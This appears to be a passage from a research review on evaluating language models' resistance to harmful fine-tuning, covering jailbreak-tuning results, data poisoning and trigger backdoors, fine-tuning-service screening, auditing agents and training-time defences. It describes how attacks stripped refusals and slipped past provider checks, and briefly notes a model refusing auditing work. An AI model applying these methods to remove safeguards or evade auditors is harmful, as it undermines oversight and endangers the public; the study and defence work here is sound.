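For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 while the model kept at least 90% of its general ability. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90, and the average scores over malicious attacks were between 0.82 and 0.85. These differences are so small that a developer choosing between these models gains very little by picking the most tamper-resistant one.

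Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. Hossain and colleagues conclude that jailbreak-tuning is typically the most severe attack, but their averages support this for only one of its three versions. All three train with LoRA, so the natural comparison is ordinary harmful LoRA fine-tuning. On average, the competing-objectives version scored 0.03 higher than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and the other two versions scored lower than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. An evaluator with a small budget could reasonably start with the competing-objectives version and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. But another attack scored higher than the competing-objectives version in a third of the models, so a claim that a model resists tampering requires tests with the wider set of attacks.

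Training on harmless book passages also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 over the two benign attacks, compared with 0.85 over the malicious ones. The researchers tried a range of settings for the benign attacks too and kept the most harmful result, whereas an ordinary developer would keep the version that did its job best. The 0.35 average therefore reflects the worst results found, not the usual effect of harmless training.

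### Opposite patterns in Llama and Qwen

Post-trained models were harder to corrupt than their base versions in one of the two main families, but easier in the other. The second result is unexpected because the base versions never learned to refuse reliably. The table shows average scores over the malicious attacks, as graded by StrongREJECT's small trained judge, which gives lower scores than GPT-4o-mini.

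| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The parts of the StrongREJECT score explain much of this. After malicious tampering, the base and post-trained versions of the 8B Llama model both refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. The difference was larger at 1B, where the post-trained version averaged 4.71 out of 5 for specificity and the base version 4.33. The Llama models that had learned to follow instructions were apparently better at answering harmful requests when they didn't refuse.

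Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from each of several models. Before tampering, the 1B Llama base model continued the text of the request in nine cases and never answered it. After a LoRA attack, it answered eight of the ten requests, although in five of those cases it continued the request first. The base model scored low before the attack because it could not hold a conversation, so its low score is not evidence of a safeguard. Mistral's base model had a similar problem, with four incoherent answers out of ten. The base model scored 0.31 before tampering, against 0.64 for the post-trained version, and would look safer if judged by those scores alone.

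In Qwen3-4B, some refusals did seem to survive. After malicious tampering, the post-trained version refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for the base version, and gave slightly less specific answers. At 8B the refusal rates were 11% and 10%, so the remaining difference came mostly from weaker answers. The researchers say only that post-training may affect tamper resistance. That caution seems right, because opposite results from two model families cannot show what post-training does in general, and some of the gaps in the table are as small as 0.03.

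### Larger models and untested safeguards

Developers mostly want to know about models larger than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary sweeps of 30 trials on two of them.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
| Competing objectives | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

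The larger models were no safer. The researchers used only 64 harmful examples in the LoRA attacks on them, compared with 1,350 in the main experiments, so a test with more examples might well produce higher scores. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

The researchers say their study is limited by this thin coverage of large models and by examining only safeguards that make a model refuse. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by removing certain documents from its pretraining data. Harmful fine-tuning might stop such a model from refusing but still leave it unable to help, and a refusal score would not reveal that inability.

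### How much harmful data an attack needs

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can train it on harmful examples alone. In other situations, harmful examples are a small part of a larger training set. This can happen when a company selects its data carelessly, or when an outsider plants harmful examples where a developer is likely to collect them. The share of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless training set is called the poisoning rate.

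In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues studied how this rate interacts with model size. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were harmful.

The researchers built three kinds of dataset, each with its own harmfulness score from 0 to 1. For harmful requests they used StrongREJECT, and for the other two they wrote similar scoring instructions. They measured every model before training and after each of five passes through the data, and called the increase the learned score. They then fitted the equation

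learned score = *α* + *β* × log *N*

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *α* depends on the model series and the poisoning rate. A positive *β* means that larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data. The table gives the results after five passes.

| Harmful part of the data | Situation it imitates | *β* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | A malicious user | 0.063 | 0.001 |
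| Answers biased against one politician | Careless selection of data | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code that is insecure only when the prompt gives a certain year | Planted data | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the StrongREJECT scale (0.063 × 2.3). The result for insecure code is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

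Gemma 2 went against the trend, with larger versions learning less from the harmful data. After correcting for having singled out this series because it looked unusual, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a real reversal at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias. They suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. The smallest Gemma 2 model may also have been unusually easy to corrupt, and the larger ones typical. Without Gemma 2, the trend becomes statistically significant for nearly every dataset and training length. But removing a series because it breaks a pattern makes the pattern look stronger, so the figures for all eight series are safer to cite.

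The study's comparison of model sizes has a more serious weakness, because the researchers used the same learning rate and batch size for every model. If those settings suited large models better, they would explain part of the trend. The later TamperBench sweeps partly address this problem. With purely harmful data and dozens of trials, Qwen3-32B ended up about as harmful as Qwen3-8B. Both findings could hold if large models learn faster from a little harmful data and smaller models catch up when the attacker has plenty of data and time. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models generally learn more from each example, but they also think safety training may be easier to remove from larger models.

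### Number or share

All of Bowen and colleagues' training sets had 5,000 examples, so doubling the poisoning rate also doubled the number of harmful examples, and the effects of the two could not be separated. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied them separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to have a backdoor: it normally refused harmful requests but complied when a trigger phrase was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

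The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference. A hundred poisoned examples would make up a little under 10% of the smallest mixture and about 0.1% of the largest. A low poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence that a large dataset is safe. If 0.1% of a million examples are suspect, a thousand could be poisoned.

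The researchers found the same pattern in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough. Souly and colleagues see these results as consistent with the 2024 results on size, since a fixed number of poisoned examples still worked on larger models even though it was a smaller share of their data.

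These experiments covered only backdoors. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests, so they would pass an ordinary refusal test. They also did about as well on standard ability tests as models trained without poisoned data. The experiments do not show how many examples it takes to remove refusals altogether, with no trigger. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), a paper on a defence against harmful fine-tuning, reports that 500 harmful examples, 10% of the training set, seriously weakened Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each of three tasks. It also found that the safety of models trained with existing methods fell sharply as the share of harmful examples rose.

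Adding clean data can even make poisoning more harmful. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own created a hidden backdoor once they added clean, contrasting examples.

Evaluators should therefore report the number of harmful examples, their share of the dataset, and the dataset's total size. "A 2% poisoning rate" could mean 20 examples or 20,000. Evaluators should also train on the full mixture that a developer would use, because testing only the harmful part may overestimate or underestimate the risk.

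### Predicting prompt attacks

Tampering tests may also be useful for closed models. A developer can fine-tune its own model internally even if users cannot, and the result might indicate what a future jailbreak could achieve. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tested this with 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had undergone unlearning, or training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. The researchers tried to restore that knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured success by the rise in accuracy on the biology part of WMDP.

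They first tested whether harmful fine-tuning does at least as well as any prompt attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks. For a stricter test, they used a private UK AI Security Institute prompt attack that only the authors affiliated with the institute knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

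So fine-tuning usually overestimates what prompt attacks can achieve, often by a very wide margin. In one version, unlearning had cut accuracy from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Using the tampering result to predict the prompt result would therefore have given an estimate 38 percentage points too high. For an open-weight model, 66% is the relevant result, because attackers can tamper with the model in the same way.

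Gentler forms of tampering better indicated which models were most vulnerable to prompt attacks. These included small disturbances to the model's internal activations, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text. Their success correlated with that of the five prompt attacks. The correlations with the institute's private attack were weaker, and remained clear only for pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text.

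The researchers also measured how much tampering adds for an evaluator who already has some prompt attacks. They used the results of four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack. The best correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack result. The improvement in predicting the worst result is modest, but the researchers think it may understate the benefit, because their prompt attacks resembled one another more than a truly new attack would.

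Several things limit how far these results reach:

- The predictions did not carry over well to other tests. When the researchers switched to the institute's own biology evaluation and allowed for its overlap with WMDP, most forms of tampering were only weakly informative.
- For models trained to refuse, the researchers had nine examples. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of them, but there was no clear correlation between the two. A private attack that unfolds over several turns of conversation did correlate with tampering, though fine-tuning generally did not exceed it.
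- All the models came from one 8-billion-parameter original, and 64 of the 65 unlearned ones were successive snapshots from eight training runs. They are much weaker evidence than 65 unrelated models.

Across all 11 attacks and 65 models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success. Attacks that work in similar ways tended to succeed on the same models, so an evaluator learns little from adding another prompt attack similar to those already tested. Combining a prompt attack, a mild form of tampering and a swept harmful fine-tuning attack is more informative.

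### Lost refusals and dangerous ability

After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of the StrongREJECT requests. Its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness, which become 0.955 and 0.938 on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting these averages into the formula gives

0.90 × (0.955 + 0.938) / 2 ≈ 0.85

which matches its published average. The main thing keeping the score below 1 is the few refusals that remain. A score like this is good evidence that the safeguard has gone, and a developer who publishes the weights should assume that other people can remove it too.

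A high StrongREJECT score is much weaker evidence that the model can help someone do serious harm. That depends on uplift, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines as the difference between what the model provides and what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. The article points out that a confident but nonsensical answer provides no uplift. StrongREJECT's judge has no expert answer to check against, so it may score such answers highly. The requests are also fairly easy, so even a correct answer may add little.

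The utility limit rules out badly damaged models but cannot fill this gap. A model that keeps 90% of its MMLU-Pro score has kept its general knowledge and reasoning, which may not include the skills a weapons project needs. The MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT scores also cannot replace each other. Over 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.39 between the changes in the two scores.

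Dombrowski and colleagues say a direct test would require realistic high-risk requests, each with a correct answer written by experts. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous, so their toolkit instead multiplies compliance by accuracy on harmless questions. They call the result only a proxy. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of written answers, which can make this proxy overstate the danger, but the loss was smaller in the larger Llama models.

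Measuring refusals separately from dangerous capabilities matters more as open-weight models improve. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation that measured both in Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China. According to this second-hand account, an expert cut the model's refusals on standard harm benchmarks from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing. The evaluators also judged its dual-use capabilities to be similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The same fall in refusals would be just as easy to produce in a model with 1 billion parameters, but it would matter far less there. To claim that a tampered model offers dangerous expert help, an evaluator needs to test it in the relevant field and have specialists check its written answers for accuracy.

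## Testing closed models through fine-tuning services

Someone who attacks a downloaded model controls the whole fine-tuning process, but an evaluator using a fine-tuning service supplies only the training data and a few settings. The provider screens the data, trains the model, may test the result before the customer can use it, and can monitor what the customer does with it. A test through such a service therefore measures the provider's safeguards as well as the model. A harmfulness score might be low because the model still refuses harmful requests, or because the provider rejected the data or a filter blocked the answers.

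### What an outsider can observe

Providers usually screen the training data before fine-tuning a model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how its Azure cloud service checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceed a set severity level, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. Customers of other services may learn less. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had never clearly explained what triggers a rejection. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that checking training examples one by one is not enough to prevent misuse.

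According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers can see a training job's status, main settings, random seed and metrics such as the loss. They can also use the versions of the model saved after each of the last three passes through the data, so an evaluator can track how safeguards weaken over part of the run. Customers can't see the weights, and an outsider can't tell whether the provider trains all of them or uses LoRA, or whether it adds its own safety examples.

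After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The guide gives neither the test prompts nor the pass thresholds. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have no separate category, so a pass is not evidence about either risk. Microsoft describes a similar check, in which software simulates a conversation with the new model. Its service keeps only whether the model is deployable, not how close it came to failing.

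Finally, the provider may filter requests and answers while the model is in use, or suspend the customer's account.

| Stage | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of data | Acceptance or rejection, sometimes with categories | The classifier, its threshold and usually the examples that caused a rejection |
| Training | Status, some settings, loss, a few saved versions | Weights, training method, any safety data the provider adds |
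| Checks on the new model | Pass or fail, sometimes with categories | Test prompts and thresholds |
| Monitoring in use | Answers, error messages, suspension of the account | Whether a filter flagged an exchange, and often whether the model or a filter refused |

The evaluator should count what happens at every stage, including the jobs that never produce a usable model. The chance that one harmful job succeeds is

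P(success) = P(accepted) × P(deployed | accepted) × P(harmful in use | deployed)

Suppose an evaluator submits 40 harmful fine-tuning jobs. The provider accepts 16 and makes 12 of the resulting models available, of which 9 are harmful. The success rate is 75% (9 of 12) among available models and 22.5% (9 of 40) among submitted jobs. The first rate measures the risk once an attack has passed the provider's checks, while the second also reflects how well those checks keep attacks out. At the second rate, an attacker would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.775⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If the provider closes the account after the first rejection, the attempts are no longer independent and the attacker's chances are much lower, so the report should also state how the provider responded to failed attempts.

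The evaluator also needs to submit harmless jobs, because a service that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. False rejections seem to happen. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had passed the company's checks but a new model trained with the same data, settings and seed had failed them. According to a reply, OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this. We can't tell from one customer's account how common the problem was, but it shows that a result can change when the customer has changed nothing. An evaluator should therefore record the date of every job and repeat some of the harmless ones later.

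### Jailbreak-tuning on commercial services

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest published test of commercial fine-tuning services. They attacked nine models from three developers, the most powerful that each company let customers fine-tune at the time.

| Developer and service | Models | Did the service screen for harmful fine-tuning? | Did the researchers test general ability? |
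|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini; some tests on GPT-4 | Yes | Yes, except on GPT-4 |
| Google, through Vertex AI | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Flash; some tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | No |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | No |

The researchers compared ordinary harmful fine-tuning with four kinds of jailbreak-tuning. Hossain and colleagues later used three of these (competing objectives, backdoors and style modulation) on open-weight models. The fourth, mismatched generalisation, uses requests for answers in a form that safety training covered poorly, such as a rarely used language. GPT-4o-mini graded each model's answers to 60 StrongREJECT requests.

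Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more, close to the maximum, on all seven models that went through the full set of tests. The same wording scored about 0.5 at most when used as a prompt to the original models. Murphy and colleagues also tried several stronger prompt attacks without fine-tuning, which scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models tested. Screening did not prevent jailbreak-tuning on either service that used it. However, Bedrock blocked some of the Claude jobs, so the comparison between attacks is incomplete for that model.

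The paper presents most scores in charts but gives exact figures for GPT-4. The table shows results after three passes through data with a smaller share of harmful examples than in the main experiments.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-4 | Requests refused | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| Mismatched-generalisation jailbreak-tuning | 52.9% | 0.20 |
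| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | 39.2% | 0.46 |

An evaluator who tried only ordinary harmful fine-tuning would have concluded that GPT-4 almost completely resisted this amount of harmful data. Style modulation did the most damage here, so competing objectives is not always the strongest attack. The mismatched-generalisation version refused about as often as the competing-objectives version but scored much lower, probably because the unusual form of its answers made them worse.

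The choice of attack mattered far more in this study than in Hossain and colleagues' tests on open weights. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after ordinary harmful fine-tuning and at least 0.7 after style modulation, whereas on open-weight models the best version of jailbreak-tuning beat ordinary LoRA fine-tuning by only 0.03 on average. The amount of harmful data and searching probably explains most of this difference. When Murphy and colleagues varied the amounts of harmful data and training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, all the attacks did similarly little damage at the weakest settings and similarly severe damage at the strongest, but jailbreak-tuning did more damage than the others in between. A service that limits data and settings tends to keep customers in that middle range, so a test of a service should include several kinds of attack.

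Screening that forces an attacker to use fewer harmful examples may protect one model reasonably well and another hardly at all. Vertex AI did not screen the data, so the researchers could also train Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmful examples alone. Compared with the mixed data of the main experiments, this raised harmfulness by around 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already near the maximum with mixed data. The researchers warn that results from Vertex AI may not hold for Google's separate Gemini API, where the models' safety behaviour is substantially different.

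### How far the results reach

Murphy and colleagues argue that companies should treat releasing any fine-tunable model as also releasing an "evil twin" that is just as capable and willing to do anything. They have strong evidence that the twin is willing, but weaker evidence that it is as capable. They gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. After jailbreak-tuning, three scored about the same as before, but GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every type of fine-tuning. An accuracy of 80% on 570 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test could miss a small loss. The researchers published no such test for Gemini or Claude.

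The confidence intervals mainly cover the choice of test requests and leave out variation between training runs. A fine-tuning job costs about $50 on average, so repeating one attack on one model five times would cost about $250. That is affordable for a few important comparisons but not for every combination of attack and model.

The researchers say they shared their findings with some of the affected companies before publication, so that the companies could add safeguards. They don't name the companies or report any reply. Anthropic had told customers in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. That was not true under deliberate attack, though it may be true for ordinary business data, which Murphy and colleagues did not test on Claude.

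### Auditing agents

A provider can see much more than an outside evaluator, and it can examine the fine-tuning data and the finished model together. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether a language model could do this examination. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4 working as an agent. It repeatedly chose its own next step, used a tool and read the result until it had enough evidence, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The audit happens after training but before the customer can use the model.

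The auditor could not see any weights. In the fullest version of the test, it could

- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset, which other models wrote after reading it in sections
- send the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models and compare the answers
- run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments on a model, adapting them to patterns in the training data
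- write and run Python code.

The adapted requests matter because a model can refuse every plain harmful request and still comply when the request has a particular form. An auditor that has read the training data can guess that form.

The researchers made 13 models through OpenAI's service from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They confirmed that each of the eight adversarial models gave harmful answers under the right conditions. Two had learned to treat a system prompt as a jailbreak, and two had learned to exchange encoded harmful messages. One was trained on insecure programs, and another wrote insecure programs only after a trigger. Another was trained on a mostly harmless dataset with a small adversarial part, and the last was trained on numbers generated by a misaligned model.

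The five benign models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer (a set of general assistant answers), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The last two were deliberately difficult cases, because the auditor might mistake an unfamiliar language for a secret code, and the teaching examples contain the same kind of flaws as an adversarial dataset.

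Egler and colleagues ran over 1,400 audits. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set had 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of adversarial audits that the auditor flagged at a given false alarm rate. The last column is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial audit gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

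| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
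| The same, plus data summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The main result, in the last row, is that asking the models questions without seeing the training data gave 56.2%, barely better than guessing. This is a problem for a customer who wants to check a model that somebody else fine-tuned. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses that situation. Its auditor has no access to the training data or weights, but can query both models and see the probabilities they give to possible next tokens, which chat answers don't reveal. The auditor also needs a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one.

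Adding tools did not always improve detection. At a 1% false alarm rate, adding summaries to the fifth set of tools cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding Python as well raised it to 56.2%. These jumps reflect the small size of the test more than the tools, because with only 100 benign audits, a 1% rate is one false alarm. With both summaries and Python, a cutoff that removed that false alarm would reduce detection from 90 of 160 audits to 10. The Wilson interval for one false alarm in 100 audits is 0.2% to 5.4%, which is too narrow because those audits covered only five models and the researchers picked the cutoff on the same data.

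Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully, and the 2023 experiments found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. The researchers labelled these models benign because nobody had meant to do harm, but a provider that also wants to catch accidental damage would count some of these alarms as correct. A provider should therefore decide whether flags cover accidental damage before measuring how often they are wrong.

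The 56.2% detection rate is also an average over eight attacks. The auditor caught every attack at least once, but its success varied widely between them, and an attacker would not choose among them at random. As with tampering tests on open weights, the rate for the hardest attack is a better estimate of how often the auditor would catch a determined attacker.

A simple audit, using only the training data and questions, took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs themselves. When another agent reviewed ten of these simple audits and then investigated further, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, up from 5.6% for a single audit. Newer models might also do better than Claude Sonnet 4 as auditors. The researchers avoided the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material, so a provider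 may need to give its auditor special permissions.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means in practice

Detection rates look different when harmless jobs greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, and the auditor performs as it did in the study.

| | Harmful jobs | Harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | About 6 | About 100 |
| Not flagged | About 4 | About 9,890 |
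| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

Only about one flagged job in 19 is harmful. In general, if a share *π* of jobs is harmful, the auditor detects a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of flagged jobs that are harmful = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With 100 harmful jobs instead of 10, the share of flagged jobs that are harmful would rise from 5% to 36% with the same auditor. A detection rate measured on a test set of mostly adversarial models is therefore a poor guide to how often a flag will be correct on a real service.

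Automatically rejecting every flagged job would turn away about 100 innocent customers to stop 6 attacks. Having people review the flagged jobs is more reasonable, since they would look at about 106 jobs instead of 10,000. But the false alarm rate is very uncertain, and across its Wilson interval the number of false alarms ranges from about 18 to about 540.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.056%. Demonstrating a rate that low takes a much larger test, with around 5,300 independent audits of harmless jobs and no false alarms. This is because the 95% upper limit on an auditor's false alarm rate is about 3/*n* if it raises none in *n* such audits. Unlike real providers, outside researchers usually don't have that many jobs to audit.

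### Which services remain

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never run fine-tuning there, according to its retirement schedule. On July 2, it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning for safety reasons or in response to research on attacks. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Safety may have played some part, but the company does not mention it in the quoted explanation.

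Google still seems to offer fine-tuning of some Gemini models. In December 2025, Google Cloud's documentation covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, and in April 2026 a Google Cloud post still presented 2.5 Flash as an option on Vertex AI. Google apparently restricts access to newer models. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because only the 2.5 models appeared as options.

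Amazon Bedrock offers fine-tuning of both closed and open-weight models. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several Llama models and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune only in the Oregon region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning* (2026) announced a method in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers, for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Results from attacks that train a model on example answers don't necessarily apply to this method.

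Claude can no longer be tested through a fine-tuning service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives September 10, 2026 as the date the model reached end of life in Oregon.

Services such as Tinker still fine-tune open-weight models for customers, and evaluators can use them to study a provider's screening and monitoring.

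### Repeating a test after the model has gone

These withdrawals have made much of the published evidence impossible to check directly. Of the nine models that Murphy and colleagues attacked, Claude 3 Haiku is no longer available for fine-tuning, and OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to shut down on October 23, 2026. The three Gemini models are older than the 2.5 models now offered to customers. That leaves GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which only existing customers can still fine-tune, and only until January 6. Egler and colleagues' audits are slightly easier to check because most of their 13 models came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo version used for one model was due to shut down on September 28.

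Even if a model stays online, repeating an attack may not give the same result, because the provider can change its screening or checks without announcing it. If the repeat fails, an outsider usually can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the provider has fixed the problem.

Researchers can preserve part of the evidence by keeping every answer, along with the model's exact version, the service, the region, the dates, the settings and the record of rejected jobs. Others can then rescore the answers with a better judge, though they may need controlled access if the answers are dangerous. Storing these records only on the provider's systems is risky. For example, OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers ran and kept tests of their models, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

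Repeating the training on an open-weight model is another partial substitute. Anyone can still rerun Murphy and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which would test whether one kind of attack does more damage than another, but not any provider's screening, checks or monitoring. To test those, evaluators need access to a service that is still running, and if the provider no longer accepts new customers, they need its agreement.

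## Testing defences applied during or after fine-tuning

A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can screen customers' data and audit the finished models. Because it also controls the training, it can change how a model learns from the data or edit the weights afterwards. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) says that such a defence should keep the model safe after training on the customer's data and let it do the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence. The second goal is easy to neglect, but it is needed because a provider could meet the first by not training the model.

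### Who can use these defences

These methods help only when the person or company running the fine-tuning wants the model to stay safe. That includes providers and honest users who train open-weight models on their own machines. A developer that publishes weights can recommend a defence but can't make anyone use it, and an attacker will train a downloaded copy without it. Developers try to stop such attackers by building safeguards into the weights before release.

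According to *SafeTune*, defences that change the training process need the task data and hours of computing, while some repairs made after fine-tuning need only the fine-tuned model and two reference models, and take seconds. A hospital that downloads a medical model that someone else fine-tuned usually has no access to the training data, so a repair may be its only option.

### Mixing in safety examples

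The simplest defence is to add harmful requests with refusals to the user's data. Training then minimises

loss on the user's examples + loss on the safety examples

If an update makes refusals less likely, the loss on the safety examples rises, and later updates make refusals more likely again. On narrow tasks, Eiras and colleagues rewrote the safety examples in the style of the user's data, which helps.

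The number of safety examples has to suit the size of the dataset. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this defence called SafeInstr on Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. When the training data were 100 harmful examples, SafeInstr cut the ASR from 95.8% to 1.2%. When the data were Alpaca's roughly 50,000 harmless examples, the ASR fell only from 86.7% to 80%. But every experiment used ten safety examples, which is about 0.02% of Alpaca, so the Alpaca result shows that ten examples are too few for a large dataset, not that mixing is a weak method.

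### Lisa

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training on safety examples and training on the user's examples in two-stage cycles, instead of mixing them. Here *w* is the weights during training, *f* is the loss on the safety examples and *h* is the loss on the user's examples.

1. Starting from weights *w*ₜ, take a fixed number of steps to reduce *f*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2)‖*w* − *w*ₜ‖². Call the result *w̃*.
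2. Starting from *w̃*, take a fixed number of steps to reduce *h*(*w*) + (*ρ*/2)‖*w* − *w̃*‖². The result is the starting point for the next cycle.

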